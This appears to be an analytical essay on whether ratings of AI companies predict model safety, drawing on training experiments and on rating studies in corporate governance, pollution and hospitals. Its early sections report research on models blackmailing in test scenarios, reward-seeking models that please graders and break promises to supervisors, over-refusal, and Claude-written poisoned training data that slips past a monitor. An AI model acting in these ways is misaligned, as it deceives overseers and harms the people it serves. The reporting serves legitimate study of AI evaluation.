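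| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those transcripts | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's written principles | 19% |

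The good conduct was much the same in the second and third rows, so the explanations seem to have made most of the difference. The result for the advice set is more surprising, because in that set the model only advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests the model acts. The advice set was also 1/28 the size of the largest set of transcripts. Almost all of its benefit came from one step, in which Claude revised each answer to agree with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

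In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These are a company's tests of its own models in invented scenarios, and the researchers don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack. The comparisons between versions are still convincing, because a bias towards Claude would affect every row of the table.

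The constitution also appears in FLI's index, where reviewers grade whether a company publishes an account of its models' intended behaviour. A company could publish such a document without training on it, and the experiments are evidence only for the effect of training.

### When testing leads to better models

Testing changes a model only if the developer acts on the results. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and blackmail was one of the problems it found. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use, so the model had learned little about how to behave as an agent. Anthropic changed the training, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% on the same tests.

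But a developer can also improve a test result without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Both models would pass the blackmail test, so a reviewer who saw only that result would have no reason to prefer Opus 4.5.

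A training method that improves a model's score on one safety test may not improve its scores on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that made a small model safer. When the agents worked towards a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On two other tests of the same weakness, it closed the gap by 2.0% in one case and widened it by 11.9% in the other. Three teams that each worked on a single refusal benchmark had similar results, with average changes close to zero on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

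Working on three to five tests at once gave much better results. For all ten faults Chen and colleagues studied, the top method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen. A developer may therefore improve its models' behaviour more by testing widely and training against every fault it finds than by training towards a few public benchmarks, which may do little more than raise scores.

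The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 evidence sheet on external testing records who tested each model, what access they had, for how long and whether they could publish. This lets the institute's reviewers see some of the difference between broad and narrow testing, but the sheet doesn't record what companies changed afterwards. OpenAI named nine outside testers, whose subjects ranged from biological weapons to covert behaviour. xAI named none but reported giving testers more than five weeks of access, longer than OpenAI's limit of three. In the same edition, xAI's model had the lowest AIR-Bench score of the eight models. Long access alone apparently doesn't ensure that a model refuses harmful requests, though xAI's testers may have been looking for something else.

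### Sound procedures that miss the problem

A company can follow a sensible procedure, such as the screening of training data for harmful content that many developers do, and still end up with a badly behaved model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that a Claude model, when instructed to and given enough attempts, could write data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but made a small research model misaligned.

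The researchers designed the contest to favour the attacker. Claude could practise against the monitor, screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often harmful data gets through by accident, but it shows that a developer can truthfully say "we screen our training data" when that data still causes harm. Raters who rely on companies' documents would have no way to notice this.

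Later safety training can also hide a fault from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained versions of GPT-4o first on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave outside coding tasks as well, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to the usual questions only about 0.1% of the time. But when the prompt resembled the coding data, a substantial share of their answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. The researchers found a similar result with a DeepSeek model.

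Reinforcement learning may cause a deeper problem, because it rewards a model for satisfying whoever or whatever grades its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version. Through invented documents, they taught one copy that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. They taught the other copy the reverse. Their measure was

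grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader opposes it

The gap should be near zero for a model that ignores the grader and close to 100 percentage points for one that follows the grader against everyone else. It tended to grow during training, while the influence of the other authorities changed comparatively little. As a check, Højmark and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

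A test of honesty showed the same pattern. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. Whether the later version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This belief had much less effect on the early version.

The versions of o3 in this experiment had received no safety training, so the size of the effect in released models is unknown. But if a company trained its models to please graders, their good test scores could be a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use, and a rating that agreed with those scores would be misleading in the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that researchers could use the method for other traits that are hard to measure because models recognise tests.

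### One recipe behind several good results

Models that do well on one safety test often do well on another. In the comparison of developers' models described earlier, those that resisted jailbreaks also tended to refuse harmful tasks as agents, even after adjusting for capability. This correlation doesn't show that making a model resist jailbreaks makes it a safer agent, because a developer that trains for both would produce the same pattern even if neither affected the other. The large differences between organisations in that study could also produce it.

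Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence that one training recipe can improve many behaviours at once. In a larger experiment, their agents trained two open models against ten kinds of failure together, including deception, sycophancy and help with serious harm. Of 340 trained versions of the smaller model, 116 improved on all ten, as did 141 of 227 versions of the larger one. The gains were uneven, with the best acceptable version of the smaller model closing 53.7% of the gap to a perfect score on sexual content but only 9.4% on help with serious harm.

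Over-refusal was the main obstacle. The researchers rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. This rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections for the smaller model. One rejected version closed 43.2% of the gap on help with serious harm and beat the best acceptable version on nine of the ten failures, so a rater who looked only at safety scores would have preferred it. In the separate experiments on single faults, the chosen methods also seemed to make models slightly worse at following instructions, though each drop was within the margin of error.

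Good results on several tests can also share a cause deeper in the model. Earlier work found that training a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect under a range of training conditions. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggests this happens because general misbehaviour fits such training data better than a narrow fault does and is more robust to disturbance.

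Training that improves one property can also improve others. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* summarises research in which training models to report their own errors also made them more willing to admit hidden objectives. In the advice experiment at Anthropic, training a model to counsel users also changed what it did as an agent. The prompt injection and sycophancy results show that improvements often don't spread this way. Correlations between finished models can't show which of these happened, so researchers have to train for one property alone and then measure the other.

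Safety ratings can miss a decisive training step because the step can be very small. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 agents write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. About 2,400 examples raised its score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents had worked towards that same audit, so the result overstates the improvement. Even so, a developer could add a few thousand examples without publishing a new policy, answering a survey or giving reviewers any other sign of the change.

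The experiments therefore support the idea that developers can make their models safer, but they are much weaker evidence that a company's grade explains that safety. The methods that Irpan and colleagues tested are public, so a company with an F can use them as easily as one with a C+. This may partly explain why Grok's refusals improved so much while xAI's grade fell. Anthropic has both a high grade and effective training, but a competitor that published an equally good constitution and never trained on it would get the same credit on FLI's indicator for behaviour specifications.

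## How well ratings of organisations have predicted outcomes in other industries

Eight companies are too few to show how closely ratings of practices usually track results. In other industries, researchers have compared ratings with outcomes such as lawsuits, pollution and deaths across hundreds or thousands of organisations. Most of the links they found were weak. Ratings based on what an organisation had already done usually predicted outcomes better than ratings of its policies and structures.

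### Corporate governance and accounting failures

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, demand grew for ratings of how well companies' boards oversee management. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) compared four of these ratings, as they stood at the end of 2005, with later events. The best known was CGQ, from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). Like GMI and TCL, it covers matters such as board membership, executive pay and takeover defences. The fourth, AGR, is based mainly on statistical analysis of companies' accounts.

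About 6% of the companies later restated their revenues or expenses, and 3.5% faced a class-action lawsuit within two years. The table shows how the odds of each differed for a company rated one standard deviation better, calculated here from the published coefficients. The restatement figures adjust for company size, debt, cash flow and similar traits, and the lawsuit figures adjust for company size and share trading.

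| Rating | Companies covered | Odds of a restatement | Odds of a class action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGR | 6,714 | 27% lower | 33% lower |
| GMI | 1,565 | 33% lower | 27% lower |
| TCL | 1,906 | 4% lower (not significant) | 14% lower (not significant) |
| CGQ | 5,059 | 8% lower (not significant) | 1% higher (not significant) |

The rating cut the odds of a restatement by a third but did little to identify which companies would have one. Using only size, debt and the other traits, a statistical model flagged 98 companies as likely to restate, and 11 of them did. With GMI added, it flagged 240, and 28 did. The model caught more of the 108 restatements with the rating, but the companies it flagged were hardly more likely to restate than those it flagged without it (11.7% against 11.2%). These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tested the model on the same companies they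 had used to build it.

Before any adjustment, companies with better CGQ scores had 46% higher odds of a class action. The link disappeared after adjustment for size and share trading. Adjusting for how much people use each model could similarly change how AI incident counts look.

ISS said it weighted CGQ's 64 variables by their correlation with risk and past performance. A formula tuned this way can fit past data well and still fail to predict later outcomes. Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010) reports that CGQ also gave companies extra credit if their directors took ISS's own courses. ISS's owner dropped the rating in February 2010. The published version of the study, *Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010), concluded that commercial governance rankings did not give shareholders useful information.

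AGR was a partial exception, and also predicted profits and share returns. Kellogg Insight points out that it was the rating least like a governance checklist. But GMI, which is built from hundreds of yes-or-no items, predicted restatements at least as well. GMI also counts whether a company has complied with securities rules, so it doesn't rate only structures.

### Pollution and fines

The environmental ratings from KLD, a firm that advises ethical investors, allow a more direct comparison between records and practices. KLD gave each company up to seven "concerns", such as hazardous waste or regulatory problems, and up to seven "strengths", such as a pollution prevention programme. Most concerns describe harm, while several strengths describe good management.

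*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared these scores with official records for 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. The table shows the results associated with one additional concern. Both columns adjust for industry, year and size, and the second also adjusts for the company's result two years earlier.

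| Outcome | With one more concern | Also adjusted for the earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The emissions figures are for the same year as the rating, so the rating was a forecast only in the sense that regulators didn't publish the figures until two years later.

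Strengths had no large or statistically significant link with any of these outcomes. Companies that KLD credited with strong pollution prevention had somewhat lower emissions and penalties, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns (a correlation of 0.25). The study measured only harms, so it couldn't show whether strengths predict successes such as cleaner products.

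A company's past emissions predicted its later emissions better than KLD's scores did. Together with industry, year and size, the KLD scores explained about 75% of the variation in emissions, and past emissions explained 83%. Adding the scores to past emissions raised the figure by only a tenth of a percentage point. In the AI forecasts, old benchmark scores similarly did about as well as company grades or better, but seven companies are too few to settle the matter. Chatterji and colleagues recommended that KLD give much more weight to past results. They cited a review of more than 100 studies in which simple rules applied to objective data nearly always beat expert judgement.

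Ratings can also change the behaviour they are meant to predict. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) examines how companies respond to ratings. Among nearly 600 companies, those with poor first ratings from KLD later improved more than the others, according to the Dutch sustainability site Duurzaam Ondernemen. AI ratings could likewise look like poor forecasts if companies with low ratings respond by improving.

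### Hospitals

American hospitals report how often they give recommended treatments, such as aspirin to a patient arriving with a heart attack. These figures count what staff did, so they reflect practice more directly than a policy document does. *Relationship between Medicare's Hospital Compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared ten such measures with death rates at 3,657 hospitals, adjusted for differences between patients.

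The difference was largest for heart attacks, for which hospitals at the 75th percentile had one-year death rates 1.2 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th. The differences were 0.1 to 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 for pneumonia. According to California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*, a Medicare official replied that the full set of 22 measures would probably have shown larger gaps.

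Another team, with Ashish Jha as lead author, reached a more favourable conclusion from similar data. *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (Commonwealth Fund, 2007) reports 7% to 15% lower odds of death at high-scoring hospitals. The two results are compatible because a reduction of this size matters to patients but is a small difference between hospitals. If 10% of patients die, for example, cutting the odds by a tenth lowers the death rate to about 9.1%.

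Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, tested whether the recommended treatments explained the differences in deaths between high- and low-scoring hospitals. For most heart attack measures, the differences were about three times as large as clinical trials of those treatments would predict. A hospital that reliably gives aspirin probably does other things well too. A rating can therefore predict results even when the practices it lists cause only part of the difference. An organisation that improves only those practices may gain less than the correlation suggests.

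Results from the Netherlands are more discouraging. Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*, examined cancer care and hip replacements at about 78 hospitals a year from 2011 to 2018. They tested 204 links between practices and outcomes such as deaths and infections. Only 27 were significant, 16 in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite one. When they tested changes within a hospital over time, five of 38 links were significant. The study could have missed weak links, and half of its outcome measures didn't adjust for how ill the patients were.

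The results of earlier studies that Salampessy and colleagues reviewed differ by type of care. For heart conditions and pneumonia, 34 of 42 links were significant, but for surgery only 5 of 58 were. A rating method that predicts one outcome may therefore fail to predict another, even within the same hospitals.

The treatments may still work despite these weak links. *Hospital‐level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures* found that, for six of eight measures, patients whose care met the standard survived longer, but the measures did not consistently separate better hospitals from worse ones. Many other things affect a hospital's results. Poor results can also lead a hospital to change its practices, as when one with many infections tightens its use of antibiotics. AI training experiments and company grades could disagree for the same reasons. A training step may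 work well but explain little of the difference between companies, and a developer may adopt good practices because its last model behaved badly.

#### Inspections and past death rates

The nearest equivalent to an audit of an AI company is hospital accreditation, in which an outside body inspects a hospital against set standards. Healthcare Dive reports on a Harvard study of 4,400 American hospitals and about 4.2 million older patients. Thirty-day death rates for medical conditions were 10.2% at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that state agencies had reviewed. For surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. The study compared two kinds of inspection, so it doesn't show what would happen without inspection.

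Other research is more favourable to accreditation. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, counted 15 studies with positive effects on patients' outcomes and five with none. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found lower 30-day death rates among patients at the Danish public hospitals that complied most fully with the standards. How fully a hospital complies may be more informative than whether it holds a certificate. The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared two American accreditors on 24 outcomes and found one significant difference, about as many as chance would produce.

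When the outcome is rare, past results aren't a dependable guide either. *A Combined Measure of Procedural Volume and Outcome to Assess Hospital Quality* examined bowel cancer surgery in Dutch hospitals. The 82 hospitals that met a mortality standard in 2010 had a death rate of 3.6% in 2011, compared with 5.0% for the seven that missed it. Hospitals that met a standard for the number of operations had a slightly higher death rate than those that didn't, 3.7% compared with 3.3%. The past death rate was the better predictor, but so few hospitals failed either standard that both differences could be due to chance.

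### Disagreement between raters

Ratings that disagree can't all be good measures of the same thing. Among the governance ratings, CGQ and GMI had a correlation of 0.48, but the correlations for the other five pairs were between -0.02 and 0.08. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) compared Medicare's star ratings with the letter grades of Leapfrog, a nonprofit, for 2,384 hospitals and found a correlation of 0.37. On a five-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least one point for 70% of hospitals and by two or more for 25%.

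The three AI ratings agree much better, at 0.7 to 0.9, but this comparison covers only five companies and the ratings share some evidence. Hospital raters also try to measure different things. Half of Leapfrog's grade comes from structures and processes, while 88% of Medicare's comes from outcomes, including patients' experience, so a hospital could deserve a good grade from one and a poor grade from the other.

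### Surveys of staff

People who work in an organisation can see whether it follows its own policies. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, a 2023 review, includes a study that surveyed 871 surgical staff at 49 American hospitals about safety culture. Hospitals with better survey scores had fewer complications after surgery once patients' risk was taken into account, but did not differ significantly in deaths or readmissions.

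*Is the maturity of hospitals' quality improvement systems associated with measures* found a similar split in 43 Spanish hospitals, using their quality improvement systems rather than staff opinion as the predictor. Hospitals with more developed systems had fewer complications but higher death rates, though the difference in death rates was not significant. Common, less severe failures may be easier to predict than deaths.

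Neither study compared a staff survey with a rating of documents at the same hospitals, so they can't show that surveys predict outcomes better. Staff may also rate their hospital's culture lower because they have seen many complications. Chatterji and colleagues cite research in which employees of the same workplace often described its management practices differently. Still, a staff survey could catch a gap between policy and practice that SaferAI would miss because it relies on published documents. FLI's questionnaire is no substitute for a staff survey, because it goes to the companies and not to a sample of their employees.

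### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The links in these studies are often too weak to detect among a handful of companies. The link between GMI's ratings and restatements is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.1. A study would need nearly 800 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.3. Only eight of the companies that FLI grades have benchmark results.

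The average correlation of 0.69 between FLI's grades and the benchmark suites is much stronger than most of the links found in other industries. This may be partly because a benchmark average varies less by chance than a rare event such as a lawsuit. But chance and capability could also have inflated the correlation, and the weaker links in other industries are a reason to expect it to fall if more companies are graded.

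AI products also change faster than factories or hospitals. A plant that pollutes heavily this year will probably do so next year, which is why past emissions predict future emissions well. Chatterji and colleagues show mathematically that a rater should give management quality less weight when results barely change from year to year, or when the measure of management is very noisy. Since developers replace their leading models within months, ratings of practices could in principle be more useful for AI than for pollution. But raters would need reasonably accurate information about those practices, which they may not have if they depend on companies' own accounts.

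Finally, governance and environmental researchers could use outcomes that courts and regulators record whether or not anyone rates the company. *Global quantitative indices reflecting provider process-of-care* describes hospital deaths as a disputed measure of quality, but hospitals at least count them in much the same way. AI has no equivalent, since neither benchmarks nor incident counts measure every company consistently.
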